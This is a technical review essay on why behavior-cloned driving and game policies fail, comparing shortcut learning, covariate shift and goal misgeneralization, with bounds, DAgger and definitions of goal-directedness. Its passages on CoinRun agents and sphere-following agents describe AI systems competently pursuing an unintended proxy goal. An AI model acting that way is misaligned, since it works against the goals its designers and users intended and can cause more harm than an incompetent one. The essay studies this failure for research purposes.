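# Behavioral cloning failures: wrong goals or supervised shortcuts?

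## How behavioral cloning works and how its failures are described

Behavioral cloning trains a neural network to imitate an expert, usually a person but sometimes another program. Engineers record the expert at work, train the network to predict the expert's actions from what the expert observed, and then let the network act on its own. The idea dates back to at least 1964, according to de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Robot arms and self-driving systems learn this way today. In *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, Cao and Xie (2026) point out that the pretraining of large language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, is also behavioral cloning.

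Cloned systems often learn to rely on a cue that merely accompanied the expert's action, and they fail when the cue no longer coincides with the right action. Researchers who study reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward, describe failures like this as the result of learning the wrong goal. Those who study image classifiers attribute them to shortcuts. The choice of description affects what people expect a failing system to do next and how they would try to repair it.

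A network that accurately predicts an expert's steering on recorded drives can still drive badly. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town by predicting an automated expert's steering angle from camera images. The expert controlled the throttle and brake. Two of the networks predicted the expert's steering about equally well on recorded drives. When the researchers let them drive, one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. More broadly, among the better-predicting half of the networks, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in absolute value.

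Newer driving models show the same gap. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark where models plan four seconds of driving from one recorded moment of human driving, 86 to 95% of the turn plans succeeded for the four models that had scores. When the six models had to drive through turns themselves, in simulators built from real driving logs, they passed only 36% on average, even under a more lenient rule. Some of the six were trained not purely by cloning but also with rule-based scores or reinforcement learning, so the 2018 pair remains the cleaner example.

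### The training objective

A *policy* is a rule, here usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to an action. The *expert* is the person or system that the policy should imitate. A *demonstration* records one run by the expert as a sequence of observations, each paired with the action the expert took. A *rollout* is a run in which the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. Theorists mostly write about states where engineers would write about observations, but the difference seldom matters below.

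Cloning picks the policy that minimizes the average prediction loss over the recorded pairs:

clone = the π in Π that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a state the expert visited, aᵢ is the action the expert took there, N is the number of recorded pairs, and Π is the set of policies the network can represent. The loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the expert's action. For a steering angle, it may be the squared difference. For a choice among a few options, it may be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, or the *log loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's choice. *Held-out error* is the same average loss, computed on expert data kept out of training.

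The formula has no term for the car's intended destination or for what happens after an action. A destination can influence training only by affecting the expert's actions. The designers did not specify any goal that one might later attribute to the clone.

### Why a rollout differs from a test set

An image classifier's test set is fixed in advance, so mislabeling one image doesn't change the next. Held-out error is therefore a fair forecast of performance in use, provided that the images in use resemble the test images.

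Suppose a driving policy starts a rollout in a state much like those in its training data, then steers slightly too little. A moment later the car is a few centimeters off the expert's line and points a degree or two away from it. The camera now records a view that is rare in the demonstrations, because the expert rarely got into that position, so training did little to shape how the policy responds to it. If the response is poor, the car moves further off the line, and the next view is even less like the training data. A change in the distribution of inputs between training and use is called *covariate shift*. In cloning, the policy often causes this shift through its own actions.

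Gao and colleagues measured the effect directly for one model, garage. They placed it in positions that a human driver had occupied inside junctions and checked whether its plan, two seconds ahead, stayed within a one-meter corridor around the human's path. The plan left the corridor on 2 to 3% of frames, compared with 12% when the model drove on from positions it had reached itself. The same models also drift on straight roads, but most of them steer back, so drift does not always grow.

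Covariate shift explains only part of the gap between a clone's prediction scores and its driving. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) observe that most work on the gap focuses on covariate shift or causal confusion (a clone's reliance on a correlate of the expert's action that did not cause it). They suggest that the usual loss also contributes, because it gives more weight to the far end of a planned path than to the near points that the car is about to drive through. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), lists further reasons, including that prediction scores penalize maneuvers that differ from the expert's but are just as good, and that rollouts depend on details of the controller and the simulator.

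Held-out error gives some information about how well a model drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work by a team at Waymo, the robotaxi company, on the effects of increasing data and computing power. Prediction loss and the failure rate in rollouts followed a power law within one family of network designs, but the relationship did not hold across different designs. The data used to measure the error also matters. When Codevilla and colleagues measured prediction error on images from side-facing cameras as well as the front one, its correlation with driving success rose from 0.39 to 0.77. The side images show roughly what a car sees when it points the wrong way.

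### The compounding-error bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage the feedback can do. Let T be the number of steps in a run, charge each step a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Then

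J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) sketches the reasoning for an expert that never randomizes. Until its first mistake, the clone has done what the expert would have done, so it is still in states the expert visits and its chance of a mistake at each step is about ε. After the first mistake, the training objective no longer constrains the clone, so in the worst case it receives the full penalty of 1 at every step from the mistake on. The total penalty is then T if the first mistake comes at the first step, T − 1 if it comes at the second, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these penalties add up to at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1), which does not exceed T²ε.

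If a run has 100 steps and the clone matches the expert 99.9% of the time, then ε = 0.001 and the bound allows up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 extra units of cost. If each mistake added one unit and did not affect the rest of the run, the extra cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The exact sum in the sketch is about 4.9, because roughly one run in ten contains a mistake, and a mistake at a random point spoils about half of the run on average.

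On some problems, expected mistakes do grow roughly quadratically with the number of steps, as the T²ε bound allows. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reproduces a formula for one such problem, a sequence-prediction task in which the learner trains on correct previous outputs but must later rely on its own. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes. The bound becomes uninformative once T²ε reaches T, because the loss is at most 1 per step. At ε = 0.001, that happens at 1,000 steps.

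The literature states the condition on ε in two ways. Ross and colleagues restate the theorem with ε measured on the expert's states, which is correct. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) cites that restatement but measures ε on the clone's own states. This looks like a slip, because a later theorem in the same paper measures ε on the expert's demonstrations and again gives T²ε. For a clone that errs at rate ε on its own states, Ross and colleagues prove a different bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Since u cannot exceed T, Spencer and colleagues' version is still true, but it leaves out the shift from the expert's states to the clone's, which makes errors compound. The distinction matters in practice because held-out error estimates ε only on the expert's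 states.

### What later theory changed

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that many researchers had read too much into the T² for more than a decade when they took it to mean that cloning is inherently worse than methods that let the learner practice. The paper studied cloning with the log loss and compared the distribution of the clone's entire runs with the expert's, whereas earlier analyses had counted mistakes step by step. If the expert is deterministic and the total reward is at most R, the clone's shortfall in reward is at most 4R·D², where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of runs (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). With n demonstrations, D² is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class.

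Neither expression contains the number of steps, T. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis. The 2010 theorem still holds, and Foster and colleagues note that it is tight even in a problem with three states. It applies to the worst policy with a given mistake rate, while their result applies to the policy that a particular training procedure produces from a given number of demonstrations. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run once they had scaled the rewards to remove the effect of length.

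The improvement requires that the same network be used at every time step, that the expert not randomize (quadratic growth can return if it does), and, most importantly, that Π contain a policy that behaves exactly like the expert. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) examined the case where Π contains no such policy. Even if some available policy is within a squared distance of ε² of the expert, log-loss cloning can return one whose squared distance is of order ε²T. Any objective that simply adds up per-step losses has the same limitation. A method that avoids this amplification exists in theory but is computationally impractical. The results also apply to next-token prediction in language models, which is a special case of cloning.

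Continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint movements, create a separate difficulty. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even though the controlled system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away by themselves. More complex policies, such as those that commit to several actions at a time or draw their actions from a diffusion model, can avoid this exponential growth. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. Cao and Xie analyzed another common remedy, dividing continuous actions into discrete bins and training with the log loss. The error from this division grows only polynomially with the length of the run if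 the dynamics are stable and the policy is suitably smooth.

Spencer and colleagues had already proposed sorting problems by difficulty. In the easy regime, the network can represent the expert, and enough data solves the problem. In the hard regime, the network cannot represent the expert, and the expert never visits some of the states that the clone reaches. In the middle regime, the network still cannot represent the expert, but the expert visits every relevant state at least occasionally, so the data contain examples of recovery. They suspected that many real applications belong to this middle regime, while the standard benchmarks of the time were all easy, and plain cloning did very well on them.

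Drift therefore depends on the conditions, and a failure in a particular system needs its own diagnosis. In the 2018 study, two conditions favored drift. The cars' actions were continuous, and the expert they imitated knew the exact map and the position of every vehicle and pedestrian, which a network with one forward-facing camera could not fully reconstruct.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

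Ross and colleagues also proposed the best-known remedy, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first clone on them.
2. Let the clone act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain on everything, and return to step 2.

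Over the rounds, the training data come to include the states the clone reaches. Training then reduces ε on those states, which is where the bound uTε applies. If a single mistake adds one unit of loss (u = 1), the running example gives 0.1 plus a constant that does not grow with T, compared with as much as 10 for plain cloning. If one wrong action ruins the whole run, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain cloning disappears.

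DAgger needs an expert who stays available to label the states the model reaches. A human expert has to supply quick, accurate controls for a vehicle that does not respond to them, which Spencer and colleagues regard as impractical in many settings. In a simulator, a program can do the labeling. Gao and colleagues retrained 5% of the parameters of the lane-keeping model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that its developers did not design for turns at junctions. On one simulator, the model passed 19% of turns before retraining, 51% after training on recorded drives and 76% after a DAgger stage, which labeled each state the model reached with a path back to the human driver's line. When the researchers left out the samples from the model's own states, the pass rate fell by 9 to 15 points, depending on the simulator.

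A further experiment suggests that it matters how the model got into those states. The team pushed the car off its line at junctions and labeled the way back. After training on this data, the model learned to undo the pushes and finished 23 of 27 such turns cleanly, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without the data. However, it did not improve at turns without a push on any of the three simulators. The experiment used only one model, and most of the comparisons rest on a single training run.

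### Shortcuts, wrong goals and lost skills

All of these theorems measure failure as a cost, which doesn't show what the policy was doing. A car that swerves at random and a car that drives smoothly to the wrong address may have the same total cost. To tell them apart, one has to look at their behavior, which the competing descriptions characterize in different ways.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. One example is a classifier that recognizes cows on grass but misses them on a beach, because grass was a reliable sign of cows in its training pictures. Held-out pictures from the same source share this correlation, so held-out error does not expose the rule. The concept also applies to cloning, but whereas something outside an image classifier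 breaks the correlation, such as a photographer who goes to the beach, a cloned policy can break it through its own actions, by steering into situations where the cue and the right action no longer go together.

*Goal misgeneralization* and *capability failure* both occur in situations that the training data did not cover. In goal misgeneralization, the system stays competent, but its behavior serves a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, its behavior stops being competent at any non-trivial task. Shortcut learning concerns the rule that a network uses, while the other two terms concern what its behavior achieves, so one failure can be both a shortcut and a misgeneralized goal. Four questions help classify a given case, and the turning failures that Gao and colleagues recorded illustrate possible answers.

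1. **Does competence survive?** On one simulator, four of the models they tested, including their own, passed 87 to 91% of straight stretches but only 33 to 56% of turns. Basic driving skill was intact up to the junction.

2. **Is there a non-trivial task that the policy still does well?** The task has to be more than a label for whatever happened. On another simulator two of the models mostly failed by not taking the turn, which leaves open that they were competently following some other path. UniAD, an older model, mostly failed by leaving the road, and it is hard to name a task that this accomplishes.

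3. **Does the policy return to that task's target when something pushes it away?** A policy that merely repeats a habitual movement can look purposeful until somebody disturbs it. The models corrected a heading error of 3 degrees well before they reached the junction. When the researchers rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry, three models each failed between a fifth and a third of the turns that they otherwise passed, though only when the rotation pointed to one particular side.

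4. **Could light tuning make the policy do the intended task?** If a little extra training is enough, the network probably had most of the necessary skill already. If it takes a great deal, the skill was probably missing. How much counts as light is a matter of judgment. The retrained openpilot model needed about one hour of training on a single graphics processor, but also about 28 hours to collect the data from its own driving.

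## A game agent that ignores the coin and a classifier that detects rulers

A cloned policy learns from labeled examples, as an image classifier does, and then acts step by step, as a reinforcement learning agent does. A standard example of failure in reinforcement learning is a game agent that runs past the coin it was supposed to collect. For classifiers, it is a skin-cancer detector that responds to rulers in the photographs. Researchers introduced the term goal misgeneralization for failures like the game agent's, and one of the two papers that established the term also applies it to the skin-cancer detector. If that extension is justified, the term should easily cover cloned policies too. If it isn't, the reasons will show what to look for in a cloned policy before calling its failure a wrong goal.

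### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and finishes by touching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play it. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward. The agents saw only pixels, and they trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for an agent to succeed by memorizing routes. In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

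For the test, the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still cleared obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, running to the end had earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward did not favor either behavior.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed the coin much less often at test time, and more randomization helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level could collect them anywhere in a level. When they made the coin invisible to the original agent, its score hardly changed, which suggests that it had collected misplaced coins only by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues' agent, however, missed the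 coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignores coins would have, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

"Reach the end of the level" is still ambiguous. The agent might have learned to run right, or to run to the wall that the coin always lay beside. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through and kept going right. The network's other output, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Two parts of one network therefore fit two different proxies, which is a good reason not to speak of *the* goal that a network has learned. The experiment supports only an attributed goal, meaning a task that describes what the agent does. Such an attribution can still be tested, because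 "run right" and "run to the wall" predicted different behavior in a new situation, and the prediction from "run to the wall" was wrong.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested on a larger scale whether attributed goals predict new behavior. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, or two such objects in successive training stages. Then they placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes per pair. They used each agent's choices on three quarters of the pairs to calculate one score per object, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The training did not require such consistent choices. The study used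 one network design and one type of task, with a single training run per agent.

It is harder to predict which cue will guide an agent. In these mazes, shape generally mattered more than color. But in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it followed color over shape, choosing the gem 89% of the time.

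### Explaining behavior by goals or by habits

To define goal misgeneralization formally, Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell purposeful behavior from habit. They took one from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that one can predict a system either from its mechanism or from goals one ascribes to it. Mechanism works better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A goal works better for the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a description of the network's mechanism would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers. For a thermostat, neither is clearly better, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

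The formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) · p(τ | d)

In the top line, R runs over a set of possible reward functions, and p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. In the bottom line, d runs over a set of devices, which are fixed rules from observations to actions, and p(τ | d) is the probability that rule d would produce τ. The weights η measure how plausible each candidate is before anyone has seen the behavior. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each R after seeing τ is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R), and the R with the most weight is the reward the policy appears to pursue.

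Each explanation divides its weight among its candidates, so the more candidates it has, the less weight each one gets. The small grid that Orseau and colleagues used had four possible goals but about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. If a system heads straight for one of four targets, a goal explains that behavior far more simply than a rule does.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid in which a system should walk to a goal square. Every accessible square was a possible goal. An agent took a best step toward its goal except for random slips, and the calculation averaged over all slip rates. A device could respond only to the type of square in front of it. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

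| Behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the old goal square after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders when it starts from a new square (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is (robust policy) | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

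For the misgeneralizing policy, the difference is 30 − 14.1 = 15.9, so the behavior is e^15.9, or about eight million, times as probable under the goal explanation as under the device explanation. The policy's reward is low because the goal has moved, so both conditions of the definition hold. For the capability failure, the difference is 3 in the other direction, so the behavior is about 20 times as probable under the device explanation. With equal prior odds, the probability of "agent" is about 0.05, which is consistent with the reported 0.0674 given the rounding in the 72 and the 69.

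Neither explanation fits the wandering policy well. The device explanation predicts its moves no better than random guessing among four moves, which gives a log loss of 50 × ln 4 ≈ 69 over 50 steps. Calling the policy a "device" here means only that no goal accounts for its behavior, since the calculation did not identify a habit.

The test was also easy, because the researchers scripted all the trajectories instead of taking them from trained networks. Three of the four behaviors are shortest paths to some square. The fourth is up to 50 random steps, after which the system follows the old route if it happens to cross it. The table shows that the formula can separate walking straight to a square from wandering, but not how it would treat a policy that smoothly repeats a habit, which is the harder case and more relevant to clones. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over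 goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they relied on judgment and the permeable wall. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues also tested the method only in small grids.

The answer also depends on which devices the observer considers. "Run right and jump when something is in the way" is a short rule that would fit much of the CoinRun agent's behavior. If that rule is included, the agent might turn out to be closer to the thermostat than to AlphaGo. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer and call the resulting probability subjective. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticizes, among others, *Measuring Goal-Directedness*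 (2024), which rates a system by how well its behavior can be predicted by assuming it maximizes a given utility function. The criticism is fair, but it matters less when the aim is to classify a particular failure. Observers who write down the candidate goals and habits in advance can at least check which of them predicts the result of the next test, as in the test with the permeable wall.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that Langosco and colleagues formalize goal-directedness but not what counts as low test reward, the other half of the definition, and that Shah and colleagues give no formal reference value either. Marklund and colleagues suggest judging how bad an outcome is by comparing it with the value that would have resulted if nobody had deployed the system, or with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences.

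Cloning does not use a reward, so somebody has to supply one to apply the formula to a cloned policy. For a driving clone, the reward might be the share of trips it completes. The formula needs no other change because it takes only behavior as input, however the policy acquired that behavior.

### Capability and goal in supervised learning

Langosco and colleagues say their agents resemble classifiers that rely on unreliable features, but add that capability and goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works and the goal corresponds to the reward function, but a classifier has no comparable division. Their example is adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have disputed whether these errors are bugs or the result of competently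 using real features that people don't notice.

The division can blur in reinforcement learning too. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats it as a sensible abstraction for describing behavior, but the agents it studies propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Improving those estimates reduces both types of failure. Judging whether a target is reachable draws on the agent's knowledge of its own abilities, and rejecting bad targets changes what the agent pursues.

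Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that covers any learning system, with or without rewards. They start by observing that two settings of a network's parameters can score equally well on the training data and still behave differently elsewhere. Their definition has two parts, neither of which mentions an environment or a sequence of actions.

A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training the model further on a small amount of data. This definition is offered provisionally, in the hope that somebody will find a better one. For a toy assistant that books flights, changing its three preference weights by hand counts as quick tuning.

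A model's behavior in some setting is *consistent with a goal* if the model performs well at that goal there without any tuning. The same behavior can be consistent with several goals, and the model doesn't have to represent any of them internally.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal, and its behavior is consistent with some other goal. Shah and colleagues chose their main examples, which include a prompted language model, by three criteria:

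1. The model behaves well in training and then badly in deployment, without further training in between.
2. It visibly keeps clear capabilities in deployment.
3. There is some non-trivial task on which it scores close to the optimum in deployment.

One of their agents shows both types of failure. It had learned by reinforcement learning to visit colored spheres in the correct order, usually by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner past the obstacles and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe the penalties. It scored far worse than a random policy. The distinction matters in practice mainly because an agent that competently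 pursues the wrong task can do more harm than an incompetent one.

A policy can also cause the shift itself, as cloned policies often do. In another example, an agent that learns continuously is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back more slowly when few are left. As it gets better at chopping, it clears most of the forest and keeps chopping, although the intended goal would require restraint. Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization, so a failure can qualify even when the policy alone caused the shift.

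Unlike the agents-and-devices definition, theirs requires that the model be capable of the intended task. This matters even for CoinRun, because Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent might not recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. If so, it lacks an ability it needs to collect the coin, and one would have to test whether light tuning supplies it. The experiments with scattered coins don't quite answer this, because they varied the coin's position during the original training instead of tuning a finished agent. They show that agents can easily learn to collect the coin in varied places, but not how much of that ability the original agent already had.

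### Are ruler and snow detectors pursuing a goal?

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues suggest that one can view spurious correlations in image classification as goal misgeneralization, using examples from earlier research. Narla and colleagues noticed in 2018 that their skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on photographs in which every wolf was in snow. It labeled pictures "wolf" if they had snow and "husky" if they didn't, whatever else they showed. Another classifier predicted pneumonia more often for X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. The appendix lists the misgeneralized goals as "detect rulers", "detect snow" and "detect hospital".

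This follows from taking the definition literally. A classifier is a learned function scored on accuracy. If rulers accompany malignant lesions in the training photographs, it can score well by detecting either tumors or rulers. If its answers follow the ruler in photographs that show only one of the two, then it detects rulers well without tuning, so its behavior is consistent with the goal of detecting rulers.

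This reading is weakest on the capability criterion. The appendix names the same surviving capability, "image feature detection", for all of these cases. That excludes very little, because any classifier whose answers depend on the picture detects some feature of it, even a useless one that responds only to brightness. In CoinRun, by contrast, an observer can see the agent's skill separately from its goal. Clearing a gap it has never met before takes skill whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the wall. A classifier produces only one label per image, so the only output that could show the surviving skill is the wrong label itself.

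The definition does contain a stricter test, light tuning. One could train the ruler classifier a little further on a small set of photographs in which rulers and malignancy are unrelated, and check whether it learns to recognize tumors much faster than a network trained from scratch. The appendix reports no such test for any of its cases, so it leaves open whether these classifiers could have done the intended task.

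The third criterion, a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task, distinguishes the cases. The wolf classifier meets the near-optimal part, because its answers matched the presence of snow. For the skin-lesion classifier, the appendix says only that a ruler made the answer "malignant" more likely. A classifier can have that tendency and still base most of its answers on the lesion. It would then detect rulers poorly and tumors somewhat unreliably, so its behavior would not be consistent with "detect rulers" in the definition's sense.

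Suppose, though, that a classifier's answers did follow the ruler perfectly. The goal "detect rulers" would then predict new errors as well as describe the recorded ones. The classifier should call healthy skin malignant whenever a ruler lies beside it, even if the ruler is a different color or half outside the frame. But saying that the classifier uses rulers as a shortcut leads to exactly the same predictions, so calling this a goal adds nothing. Calling "run right" a goal in CoinRun does add a prediction, because it implies that the agent will find a way past new obstacles and keep going right, using whatever moves the level requires.

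Any classification rule d, which gives image x the label d(x), has a corresponding reward R_d that is 1 for the label d(x) and 0 for any other. The policy that maximizes R_d is d. If we assume the same random errors for the goal and the rule, then p(τ | R_d) = p(τ | d) for every series τ of images and labels. Evidence about the classifier's answers therefore can't favor the goal over the rule, and the choice between them depends only on the weights assigned to them in advance. Since "detect rulers" is about as simple as a goal as it is as a rule, the classifier belongs in the same category as the thermostat.

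A task with many steps can break this tie. If an agent heads for the same square from every starting point, naming that square as its goal explains all its different moves, whereas a rule that lists the moves would be long. A cloned policy also acts over many steps, so its behavior can in principle provide this kind of evidence, which a classifier's labels can't.

Calling the ruler example goal misgeneralization therefore stretches the term too far, at least on the evidence in the appendix. Shah and colleagues limit the term in their main text to robustness failures in which behavior remains coherent and some competence stays intact. If detecting a feature is enough competence and following it is enough coherence, almost every spurious correlation qualifies, and the term no longer distinguishes the failures that made it useful from other robustness failures.

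### Newer definitions

A classifier can learn an unintended task that is harder than finding a ruler. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right during training. The model might learn to recognize correct code, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two produce different labels only for code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. Predicting a person's mistakes on unfamiliar code is hard, so a model that did it well would clearly satisfy the third criterion of Shah and colleagues. The agents-and-devices comparison would still end in a tie because the model gives one answer at a time, so the two definitions can give different results for the same system.

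Friedl and colleagues give their own definition, using diagrams of what causes what in an environment. A system misgeneralizes its goal if its policy is optimal for the training objective on all the training distributions, but on some new distributions is optimal for a different objective and does very badly on the original one. They prove that if the training distributions don't distinguish the intended objective from a substantially different one, a training method that may return any system optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong objective on other distributions. They say their results also apply to systems that are not agents.

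The definition requires optimal behavior, a far stricter standard than real networks meet, and a classifier that merely leans toward rulers would fail it. The definition is too permissive in another respect. As the main text states it, the alternative objective can be anything, including one that rewards every action equally and so makes every policy optimal. The theorem rules out that case by requiring that anything optimal for the alternative do very badly on the original. But it would still allow an objective that rewards a system for whatever it outputs. The older definition needs its informal condition that the task be non-trivial, and the newer mathematics has not replaced that condition.

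In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) write that goal misgeneralization is similar to shortcut learning but emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. They assume a true goal and a proxy goal, both reward functions, and define two kinds of game level. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than an amount C short of the best possible true return. Misgeneralization becomes a risk when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

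Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average. A policy that pursues the proxy on every level loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, training can end with such a policy, and its average return in deployment can be more than βC below the best possible. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not model which policy a network would tend to learn.

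The second theorem concerns training against an adversary that picks levels with high *regret*, the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return. If a policy ignores the true goal, the adversary can focus on the levels where this lowers its return. Any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best return on every distribution of the levels, including the one in deployment.

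The team trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, moving it off the dish in 1% of levels was enough, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun doesn't apply to every environment. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze with 1%, and some with less. In a more complex game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training, apparently because it estimated inaccurately how much reward a level could yield.

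The arithmetic of the first theorem also applies to cloning. Suppose a cue matches the expert's action on all but a fraction α of the recorded steps. A clone that always follows the cue then has a held-out error of α, counting each mismatch as 1. Engineers who accept errors of that size have no reason, based on the score, to reject this clone in favor of one that learned the right rule. The second theorem's remedy is harder to transfer because it requires the ability to generate the revealing situations and a reliable reward in them. Someone who clones from recordings has neither and would have to go back to the expert for more labels.

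## Imitators that brake because the brake light is on

Two networks are trained to drive from the same recordings. One receives images showing the dashboard and the view through the windshield, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. An indicator on the dashboard lights up as soon as the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian is in the way.

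De Haan and colleagues use this example to illustrate causal confusion, and they report no measurements for it. They call the light a *nuisance variable*, an input that is correlated with the expert's action but did not influence it. Extra information should help a learner, or at worst make no difference, so they regard it as a telltale symptom of causal confusion when a clone with more information acts worse.

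### Seeing the light and switching it on

De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The state at time t has several components, such as the pedestrian's position and the brake light. The previous state and the expert's previous action influence all the components, but only some, such as the pedestrian's position, influence the expert's next action.

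The brake light and the braking coincide because they have a common cause. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, and the braking turns on the light. A moment later the pedestrian is usually still there, and the driver keeps braking for that reason, not because of the light.

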